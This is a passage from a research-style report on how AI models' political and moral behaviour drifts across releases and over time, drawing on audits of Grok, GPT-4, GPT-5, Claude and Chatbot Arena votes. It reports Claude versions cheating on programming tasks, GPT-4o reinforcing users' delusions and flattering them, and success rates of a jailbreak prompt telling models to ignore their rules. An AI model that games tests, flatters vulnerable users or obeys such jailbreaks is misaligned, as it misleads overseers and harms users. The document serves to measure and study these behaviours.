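Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Each release had 250 conversations and gave 150 answers to each type of user. The table shows how often each release took a position and its average position.

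| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Timoneda concludes that Grok stopped accommodating liberal users but still accommodated conservative ones. Among liberals, the answers changed only for strongly liberal users, since moderate liberals got a neutral answer from both releases. Grok 4.3's positions for conservatives were no more restrictive than Grok 3's, and for moderate conservatives they were less restrictive. But Grok 4.3 answered conservatives much more often.

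Some of these figures are based on very little data. Grok 3 took a position only twice when talking with strongly conservative users, and a single judge, GPT-5.5, scored the comparison. The fall from 9.24 to 4.41 is better supported because it is based on 34 answers from Grok 3, which came from at least 28 separate conversations, and 44 from Grok 4.3.

The comparison cannot show which release introduced the change, because xAI released other models in between, including Grok 4. It also cannot show whether xAI intended the change, although Timoneda notes that its direction matches Elon Musk's public statements. The instructions that xAI added to @grok in July 2025 are an unlikely cause, since Timoneda queried the models through the API.

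### Why the average barely moved

If refusals count as 5, the midpoint of the scale, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72. An auditor who saw only these averages would probably report two centrist models. Refusals made up 87% of Grok 3's answers and 80% of Grok 4.3's, so most of the scores were fives. Grok 3's opposite answers to liberals and conservatives also partly cancelled out.

The fall is larger when refusals are left out, from 5.74 to 3.58, but part of it came from a change in which users got an answer. Grok 3 took 100 positions, 78 of them with liberal users, while Grok 4.3 took 150, only 66 of them with liberal users. If Grok 4.3 had taken positions with the same mix of users as Grok 3, its average would have been 4.45. About 1.3 points of the fall therefore came from what Grok said to each type of user, and the other 0.9 from which users got an answer. This calculation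 uses Kitagawa's split again, with types of user in place of models.

Systems that behave very differently can have the same average. A system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, and one that answers 10 to liberals and 0 to conservatives would all average 5. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position in all 900 of its abortion answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in at most 5% of its answers to anyone else. Both average close to 5, so replacing one with the other would hardly change the average, even though it would change how often strongly conservative users got an answer that took a position.

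Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so Timoneda could make the comparison only because he had saved the February conversations. Another judge can still score them, but they cover only abortion, and the user reveals an identity in every one. They therefore can't show how Grok 3 would have answered a user who revealed nothing, or whether its accommodation spread to other subjects. Grok 4.3's accommodation did spread. When asked whether people should have free access to guns, it replied with a bare "Yes" in 35% of the positions it took with strongly anti-abortion users, and never with users who supported abortion rights.

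### Political questionnaires and moral vignettes

Studies of more than two releases have mostly used questionnaires. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*. They identified each version by date, presented it with political statements in several prompts, and separately tested how well it could imitate a liberal or a conservative. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning, though they still produced progressive profiles on personality tests.

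This does not establish that ChatGPT's users now get less left-leaning answers. Timoneda cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion also differed by more than three points depending on the user, which a questionnaire without a user can't detect.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared 21 models with the American public. He gave the models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour and asked how wrong each was, from 0 to 4. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for a 2015 study. Most of the descriptions test one of the six "foundations" in psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one that tests loyalty, an employee jokes with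 competitors about how badly his company did last year.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. In Haidt's theory this is a liberal pattern. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average in the same liberal direction.

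Kirgis calls his results preliminary. Size may not be the reason for the trend, because the more capable models in his sample were often also newer and trained on different data by different methods. He also judged distance from a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out some of the differences between models. Earlier work by Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models matching human moral and political values more closely, according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026).

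Kirgis's results for OpenAI's models also seem to conflict with those of Aksoy's team. The models moved in a liberal direction in one study and away from the left in the other. Both results could be right, because judging how wrong it is to mock your employer is a different task from agreeing with a political statement, and Kirgis's sample ended before GPT-5. But the conflict is a good reason to distrust any general claim that models are becoming more or less left-wing.

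### Steady movement or jumps

Four GPT versions spread over several years, or two versions of Grok, are too few to distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden change. The best series comes from conduct instead of stated positions. Ozer and colleagues measured cheating on programming tasks in nine Claude versions released within about a year. The rates for the two product lines with several versions were:

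| Line | Cheating rate, in order of release |
|---|---|
| Sonnet | 77% (4.5), 73% (4.6), 80% (5), 0% (5.5) |
| Opus | 55% (4.5), 70% (4.8), 2% (5), 0% (5.5) |

Both lines changed little or got worse, then dropped almost to zero in a single release. A forecast based on the earlier releases would have been badly wrong.

Further evidence suggests that releases differ without moving steadily in one direction. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model lines, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five trust-related benchmarks, with three prompt templates per benchmark. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than expected from chance. The study averaged the size of the changes and ignored their direction, so a line that moved back and forth could give the same result as one that moved steadily.

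*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines whether the format of the answer options affects a model's moral verdicts. The effect was strongest in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it did not fall steadily with each generation and remained substantial in the newest models.

There is some evidence that newer models accommodate a wider range of views. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found this tendency when it measured how far a model would move towards a moral view that differed from its own. Grok showed the opposite trend in its treatment of strongly liberal users, so even if the general trend is real, it is a poor predictor of any one company's next release. Studies that cover more versions of each model line would help, and Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) covers editions of 14 models.

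The evidence that model lines differ between companies is stronger. Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to cluster together, with most of OpenAI's in a group of their own. Differences in scoring probably don't explain this, because he scored xAI's models and most of OpenAI's by the same method, yet xAI's were much closer to the human average.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and measured how widely each model's answers spread. The spread was 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.080 for the much later GPT-4.1, but 0.453 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. On this measure, the gap between companies is far larger than the gap between OpenAI's releases.

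Companies also differ in how their models handle requests that conflict with a moral rule. In a benchmark described in The Decoder's *same prompt different morals how frontier ai models diverge on ethical dilemmas*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that broke such a rule. Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Opus 4.7 was one of the three judges, although they decided by majority vote.

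### Why a successor may resemble its predecessor

Much of a model's tendency to take one side seems to come from post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested them at intervals during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

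The largest and fastest changes came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The models' answers shifted toward the slant of the examples. WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, was 72% neutral on these topics. Training a Llama model on it raised neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the rise was nearly complete after a tenth of the training. Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, was 67% supportive. Training the same model on it raised supportive answers by 15 points and left neutral ones almost unchanged. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, with no particular opinions in mind.

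The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour answers that raters preferred over ones they rejected. With two standard datasets, it changed the models much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is a little too strong, since one of the three methods raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. The researchers attribute the generally small effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style. When they created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one method moved the models' positions substantially. Another, PPO, still moved them very little, because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model.

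A company that reuses its example answers will therefore tend to pass on the old model's positions, and replacing them may change those positions unintentionally. However, Bhatia and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion weights and did not examine pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Leading companies' training is much more elaborate, and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that changing the rewards in a later stage can have a large effect.

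Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on how present behaviour may persist in future models, gives further reasons for continuity. Companies train new models partly on text written by older ones. Experiments suggest that this training can pass on the older models' tendencies even after researchers filter out the examples that display them. In the WildChat result, a simple case of such inheritance, GPT-3.5's neutrality reappeared in another company's model.

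The essay also argues that companies find it hard to change their behavioural specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave. A substantial rewrite needs fresh agreement among lawyers, engineers and executives. A company may have built its training methods around the old text. It also knows from billions of conversations where the current rules fail, while new rules could fail in ways that nobody has seen. People who wrote the original may also be attached to it.

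People outside the company also give it reasons to keep a model's positions stable from one release to the next. Users dislike sudden changes, as OpenAI learned when it tried to drop GPT-4o, and developers write software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests. If the public comes to expect impartial answers about politicians, people would notice if a company abandoned impartiality.

These arguments are plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how strong the resistance is. It concedes that a company can probably change a narrow, easily noticed behaviour by training against it, but says broad attitudes are likely to be harder to shift. The sudden end of cheating in the Claude line fits that concession. A stable specification also doesn't guarantee stable or even-handed behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both claim political neutrality, yet Timoneda found that GPT-5.5 accommodated liberals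 more than conservatives, while Claude answered strong conservatives far more often than it answered anyone else.

A company's costs and aims can also change between releases. Timoneda gives a public controversy, a new regulation and a change of leadership as examples of causes. Because the company can repeat post-training without retraining the whole model, it can act on such a change fairly cheaply.

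### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two releases can give different answers for reasons, such as model size, that have little to do with a change in the company's approach. Comparing Claude Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 mixes a change of generation with a change of product line. The drop in cheating is convincing because it also appears from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5. Where a company sells models in several sizes, testers should compare releases of the same size.

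A model's answers can also depend on how the questions are worded. *Beyond Sycophancy* tested a sample of moral dilemmas in two additional wordings. Each model's most common answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of dilemmas, depending on the model. A tester who used one wording in 2025 and another in 2026 could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in values. Testing both releases with the same set of several wordings is safer than relying on one.

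Hosting and settings can produce differences too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found differences of up to about 3 percentage points between servers. Reasoning had a much larger effect. With reasoning off, a small Qwen model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful scored about 30 points worse than a comparison model, but the gap was only about 1 point with reasoning on. If the old release answers directly and the new one reasons first, testers should run both releases in both modes where they can.

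If a company switches reasoning on by default in its new release, users experience the new model and the new setting together, so holding settings fixed isn't always right. Testing each release with its default settings measures the combined effect, and testing with matched settings helps show how much of it comes from the model.

Testers need to record refusals separately, broken down by type of user, as in the Grok comparison. They also need to know how often a model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* repeated identical prompts after two to four weeks and found that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model matched its earlier answers only 85.6% of the time after a few days. A 10% difference between two releases would therefore be notable for those Claude models but not for that GPT model.

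Testers should use dated snapshots and, if possible, more than one of each named model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) includes several snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 to April 2024, and two of GPT-4o. This lets researchers check whether GPT-4o differs from GPT-4 by more than the two GPT-4o snapshots differ from each other.

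## One model name tested on two dates

OpenAI and xAI identified the updates behind the incidents of 2025, but outsiders usually have much less information. When tests of the same model name produce different answers on two dates, they have to work out whether the provider changed the model, changed something around it, or changed nothing.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. This early comparison was much discussed but is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as snapshots, so the researchers could give them the same questions with the same settings. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

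| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Answers a sensitive question | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Answers it when a "jailbreak" prompt tells it to ignore its rules | 78.0 | 31.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Writes code that passes its tests as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
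| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

The clearest change in values was in answers to opinion questions. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, and the June version answered only 22.1%. In one example, the June version replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both months, but 27% of its answers changed. Chance explains little of this, because when questions were asked twice, the March version's answers differed on only 2.8% of them and the June version's on 7.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls these reruns the closest published counterpart of its own null test.

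A small change in an average can hide many changed answers. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

### Behaviour and capability

Many users already believed GPT-4 was getting worse and took the paper as proof. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Pre-training gives a model its capabilities, and the fine-tuning that companies regularly repeat afterwards shapes how it uses them, so a model can stop doing something it is still able to do.

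The coding result fits this objection well. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail an automatic check. With the marks removed, its code passed more often than the March version's.

The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret because the first version of the paper tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The apparent collapse in mathematical ability was a change in the model's usual guess.

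Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, which produced the figures in the table. The March version still did much better. The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March version could recognise an even number as composite.

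The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, even when the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the gap between the versions was much smaller (59.6% against 51.0%).

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the paper did not show a loss of capability. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or deteriorating. But the objection matters less for values, which are a matter of behaviour. If a model stops giving opinions, it has changed for its users even if it is still able to give them.

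Chen and colleagues had both snapshots, so they could be confident that the change in version caused the differences. They could only guess what OpenAI had changed between the two, and suggested that GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions because of a stronger safety layer.

*ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers over several months. The model's score on a reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April, then stayed fairly stable until another shift between June and July. The researchers had to infer version changes from these shifts, and they concluded that OpenAI had probably updated the model around each one. Updates would produce sudden jumps separated by stable periods, but a change in the test could too.

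### The Princeton audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The team, based mainly at Princeton University, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Of the 14 opening messages, five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracies and four covered other subjects, such as AI consciousness. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting, easily led user.

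The researchers sent each opening message to both GPT-4o and GPT-5, once in ChatGPT and once through the API. In ChatGPT, research assistants copied the messages in by hand, using new accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next. For the API, the team used the aliases chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI provided to give developers access to the models used in ChatGPT.

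Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four harmful and four protective behaviours. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total strength per reply, as graded by the two assistants.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
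| – reinforces a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| – sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| – refers the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| – pushes back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 showed less than a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o. It also showed slightly more protective behaviour, but the difference was within the margin of error. The two models referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is safer for a user who is getting worse.

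Testing only through the API would have exaggerated the effect of replacing GPT-4o. Harmful behaviour fell by 10.75 points from GPT-4o to its replacement in the API, but by only 5.14 points in ChatGPT, where most people use them.

ChatGPT's safety routing may explain part of this difference, because some replies that the team graded as GPT-4o's may have come from GPT-5. This would help explain why GPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as much in ChatGPT as through the API, where Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign of routing. ChatGPT's system prompt could also have contributed.

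The audit used only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and only one kind of simulated user. The graders also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two assistants' scores for total harmful and protective behaviour correlated at 0.52. For individual behaviours, the correlation ranged from 0.68 for referring users to help to 0.09 for harmful advice, with sycophancy at 0.21. GPT-5's scores agreed with each assistant's better than the assistants' agreed with each other. The large differences between models do not depend on who graded them, but the audit's figures for sycophancy and harmful advice are weak evidence on their own.

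### The reversal between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with an earlier test of the same two aliases. Paech had created *Spiral-Bench*, the test on which they based their audit, and had run it in mid-August, soon after GPT-5's launch. To make the comparison fair, the team kept only the 14 opening messages common to both tests and used GPT-5's grades for both dates.

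In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, it showed more protective behaviour than harmful behaviour, though the size of the gap depends on the grader. Under GPT-5's grades, the gap was roughly the same order of magnitude as in August, but under the assistants' grades, protective behaviour was only 2.6 times as common as harmful behaviour. The assistants did not grade the August conversations.

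The most obvious possible cause of the change is the October update that trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI announced the update on 3 October and began rolling it out in ChatGPT that day. But Kirgis and colleagues date their retest only to "early October", and their timeline of ChatGPT's development in 2025 does not mention the update. It is therefore unclear from public sources whether the retest came before or after it.

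Even an exact date for the retest might not show which version gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to. The alias was supposed to follow the version in ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not say when it switched versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the alias from August to October 2025, although since February 2026 it has recorded version changes for later ChatGPT aliases. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* now describes the alias as pointing to the snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT", without giving a date.

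The kind of change the audit found fits the update well. OpenAI compared its 15 August and 3 October versions on several kinds of difficult prompt. Acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on prompts about emotional reliance on the chatbot, and by even more on prompts involving psychosis or mania. On extremism and threatening hate speech, they changed by about one point. OpenAI built the two new tests around cases that its models had been getting wrong, so the gains are larger than users would have seen in ordinary conversations. Still, the update changed the behaviour that the audit measured much more than most others.

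OpenAI also said the update would help ChatGPT calm conversations down and direct people to real-world help. In the October retest through the API, these two behaviours made up 3.13 of the 5.05 points for protective behaviour.

Several other explanations are possible:

- **Sampling noise.** Fourteen conversations can give a misleading average. But in October, protective behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by 3.1 points, which is two to three standard errors from zero. Noise would have to explain that gap and the large opposite gap in August as well, which is very unlikely.
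- **Hosting.** The October test went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI providers. Paech's software works with OpenRouter and other services, so the August test may have taken a different route. However, GPT-4o's scores were about the same on both dates, even though they had plenty of room to improve. A difference in hosting would have had to affect only GPT-5.
- **Grading or the simulated user.** The grader was a dated snapshot of GPT-5, and a change in Kimi K2's behaviour should have affected the conversations with GPT-4o too.
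- **Routing.** Safety routing could have changed the results in ChatGPT, but the reversal appeared in the API.
- **An earlier, unannounced update.** OpenAI could have moved the alias at any time between the two tests. The evidence does not rule this out.

The starting version is also uncertain. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August but compared the October update with a version dated 15 August, so Paech's mid-August test may have run on either the launch version or a slightly later one.

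Comparisons can also go wrong when two models share a name, as early reports on Spiral-Bench suggest. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 was among the safest models on the test, with a score above 86, which is hard to reconcile with the poor August results for gpt-5-chat-latest. The high score may belong to the reasoning model that OpenAI sold to developers as gpt-5. Confusing the two would not explain the reversal, since it would have made the August results look better. But anyone who later compared a new result with "GPT-5 in August" could find an improvement or a decline, depending on which model they meant.

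A new snapshot behind the alias is by far the most likely cause of the reversal, and the 3 October update is the best candidate. If so, some of the improvement the audit found between GPT-4o and GPT-5 came from updating GPT-5 rather than from replacing GPT-4o. The audit can't show how much, because nobody ran the same test on GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August.

The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues supports the rule that a test result for an alias needs a date, and that the alias needs a new test after each update. It does not support their broader conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change so much under the same name, because the other alias they tested gave stable results over the same two months.

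### Daily questions during the 2024 US election

Frequent testing can show when a change happened, which makes it easier to match the change to an event. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024, most of them almost every day. They wrote 573 questions about the election and varied each one with additions such as "I am a Democrat".

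Some of the models could search the web, so news could change their answers. The others could not, so any change in their answers had to come from the model, the provider's software around it, or the researchers' own equipment.

To compare thousands of free-text answers, the researchers used software that turns each answer into 384 numbers representing its meaning. For every question, they measured how far each day's answer was from the model's average answer over the whole study. A lasting jump in this distance is a step change. They found three dates with step changes among the offline models:

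| Date | Models affected | Known cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Several Claude and GPT models | None |
| 24 September | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest example | None |
| 2 October | GPT-4o only | OpenAI moved the gpt-4o alias from its May snapshot to its August snapshot |

The October change shows how outside researchers can trace a change to its cause. The researchers had chosen to query the alias, the date matched the alias's known move to a new snapshot, and no other model changed. This evidence identifies the new snapshot as the cause, but the distance alone does not show whether GPT-4o's political positions changed or only its wording.

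The examples from September suggest that much of the change was in wording. When asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give percentages both before and after 3 September, but after that date its answer began with an apology. Some changes were more substantial. On 24 September, the model declined to predict how people with different incomes would vote. A day later it still declined, but added that lower-income voters might lean Democratic.

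The method also makes some changes harder to see than others. If an update comes exactly halfway through a study, the answers before and after it are equally far from the overall average, so the graph shows no step. The midpoint of this study was 17 September. A small shift on 24 September would produce a step less than half as tall as the same shift would on 3 September or 2 October. Measuring the distance from the first week's answers would avoid this problem.

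### When rival companies' models change together

The step on 3 September is the hardest to explain as an update. Anthropic and OpenAI do not share models or servers, so it would be a considerable coincidence if both changed several models that day without announcing it. The researchers had also fixed two of their Claude models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to dated snapshots, so new weights are unlikely to explain any change in those two.

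All of these models did share the researchers' own system, which sent the questions, added an instruction to answer in 100 words or fewer, cut off long answers and converted the text into numbers. A change anywhere in that system could have affected models from both companies at once.

Three details make this more likely. Cen and colleagues switched to a different model from a third company, Perplexity, on 3 September, so they were changing their system around that date. The step was prominent in questions that asked for predictions but not in questions about how elections work, as one would expect if someone had edited only some of the prompts. And GPT-4o showed the step when the researchers queried it directly, but not through separate software that let it search the web.

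None of this is conclusive. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro went through the same system as the other offline models and showed no step, although its answers varied so much from day to day that a small step would have been hard to see. The web-search versions often ran out of space before answering the question, which could have hidden a change. Cen and colleagues raise the possibility that companies adjusted their election safeguards in response to events. Two companies could have done so at about the same time, and such safeguards can change without new weights. But a single fault or edit in the measuring system could explain the changes in both companies' models, so it is the better first guess.

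In the same study, the web-search version of GPT-4o's answers to every kind of question shifted in mid-October. The researchers trace this shift to their own setup. More of the answers had begun to break off at the study's limit of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which could account for the change. An analyst who saw only the graph might have reported an unannounced update.

Testers can prepare for such cases by saving the exact text and settings of every request along with the answers. If the requests before and after 3 September were identical, the measuring system would be a much less likely cause of the step. If they differed, sending both versions to the same dated Claude snapshot would show how much of the step came from the difference.

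## Chatbot Arena: fixed models and stricter judges

Like a test's software, the standards of the people who rate chatbots can drift, making an unchanged model seem to get better or worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026) gives the best evidence that this happens.

The evidence comes from Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of fixed models, all of them dated snapshots or models with published weights. They estimated:

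chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own level, so better models joining the site do not affect β. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

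The monthly rate should not be multiplied over the whole period, because most pairs were on the site together for only a few months, so β is largely an average of many short trends. When each month is estimated separately, the share in August 2024 is 17.8 points higher than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. Some of that rise came from a jump in the final week, when traffic surged.

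The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Models improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. But judges also became stricter, and the two trends roughly cancelled out, much as opposing trends did in American opinion on same-sex relationships before 1991.

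### A threshold and a ranking

The researchers describe a vote with a simple model. Let q(A) and q(B) be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept:

both are bad, if the larger of q(A) and q(B) is below r

otherwise A wins, if q(A) is greater than q(B)

Suppose the two answers have a quality of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 chooses the first answer, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. Raising the threshold therefore changes whether the voter accepts the first answer, but not which answer is better.

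The 2024 votes fit this pattern. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes (votes for one answer or the other) did not change. The 95% interval for the change in that share over the seven months is −1.9 to +1.9 points. If voters had become careless, they would have chosen the stronger model less often.

The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models. A higher threshold can also change the share, because it removes some comparisons from the decisive votes, and the stronger model may have won those at a different rate from the rest.

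In this model, "both are bad" votes can become more common because voters raise their thresholds or because they look more closely and notice more flaws. The data cannot separate these two changes, and the researchers count both as stricter judging. But the answers may also have become worse, for example because people asked harder questions or a host changed a model's settings.

### Returning voters and newcomers

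Verdicts could also become stricter through cohort replacement among the judges, if sceptics gradually took the place of early enthusiasts.

To test this, the researchers followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Compared with their own earlier votes, these voters became stricter by 1.90 points a month. In a narrower test, limited to cases where the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, strictness rose by 2.30 points a month (standard error 0.68). Turnover therefore can't explain the whole trend.

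Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. Among each identifier's first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. These voters had no recorded experience of the site, so they may have brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere.

Together, these tests amount to an age-period-cohort analysis of the judges, where cohort is the date of a judge's first vote and age is the time since then. The trend within voters (1.90) is the sum of the age and period slopes, and the trend among newcomers (1.25) is the sum of the period and cohort slopes. As with social trust, the separate slopes can't be determined from the data. The period slope is 1.25 if the date of the first vote has no effect of its own, or 1.90 if the time since then has no effect.

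If the period slope were zero, voters would have to become 1.90 points stricter with each month since their first vote, and each month's newcomers would have to be 1.25 points stricter than the previous month's for reasons unrelated to the date. A change that affected all voters at the same time is a simpler explanation, although the two figures come from different groups of voters and are only roughly comparable.

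People vote at different rates, so measuring experience in votes instead of months avoids part of the problem. With the number of earlier votes held constant, the same voters still became 1.50 points stricter each month. The change seems to have been gradual, because seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters stricter in the next.

### Prompts, hosting and the voting page

Harder prompts explain little of the trend, as far as the researchers could measure difficulty. The trend was still 1.57 points a month after they controlled for language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 for easy, one-question prompts in English. But the data include no text, so nobody can check whether voters judged the same prompt more harshly later. Frequently repeated prompts gave a similar estimate (1.61), but its margin of error was too wide to exclude zero.

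The researchers also calculated how strongly unmeasured prompt features would have to affect votes to account for the trend. If the unmeasured features were as strongly related to the date as the measured ones, all prompt features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes. The measured features explain only 2%, so an effect that large is unlikely, though not impossible.

The site's developers changed the voting page's code 56 times during the study. Comparing votes only within the periods between changes still gives a rise of 1.03 points a month. Dividing the votes only at the eleven largest changes gives a rise of 2.61. The page changes therefore don't account for the trend, but its estimated size depends heavily on how the researchers handle them.

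Changes in hosting are harder to rule out. The researchers checked the length of each model's answers for signs of a new system prompt or answer limit. Length was stable for only 8 of the 40 models, and for pairs of those models the rise was 1.16 points a month. These pairs cover different dates from the full sample, so the gap between 1.16 and the full sample's 1.71 does not measure the effect of hosting. The check would also miss a change that affected the content of a model's answers but not their length.

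The weakest part of the evidence is that voters are identified by network address. A household or office can count as one voter, so some of the change "within" a voter may be turnover among people who share an address. A person who changes networks can count as several voters, so some apparent newcomers may be regular visitors with a new address.

Stricter judging is still the best explanation for most of the rise, because the trend appears in every group of models and in each of the seven most common languages. Why judging became stricter is less certain. Better AI may have raised people's expectations, but the models on the site improved at a nearly constant rate, so the effect of better models can't be separated from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months.

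### Correcting the drift with other models

A tester can find out whether one model has changed without knowing why the judges changed. For each of 18 fixed models with many votes, the researchers estimated the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted these changes from the results for the model's own pairs.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, with an average trend of 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

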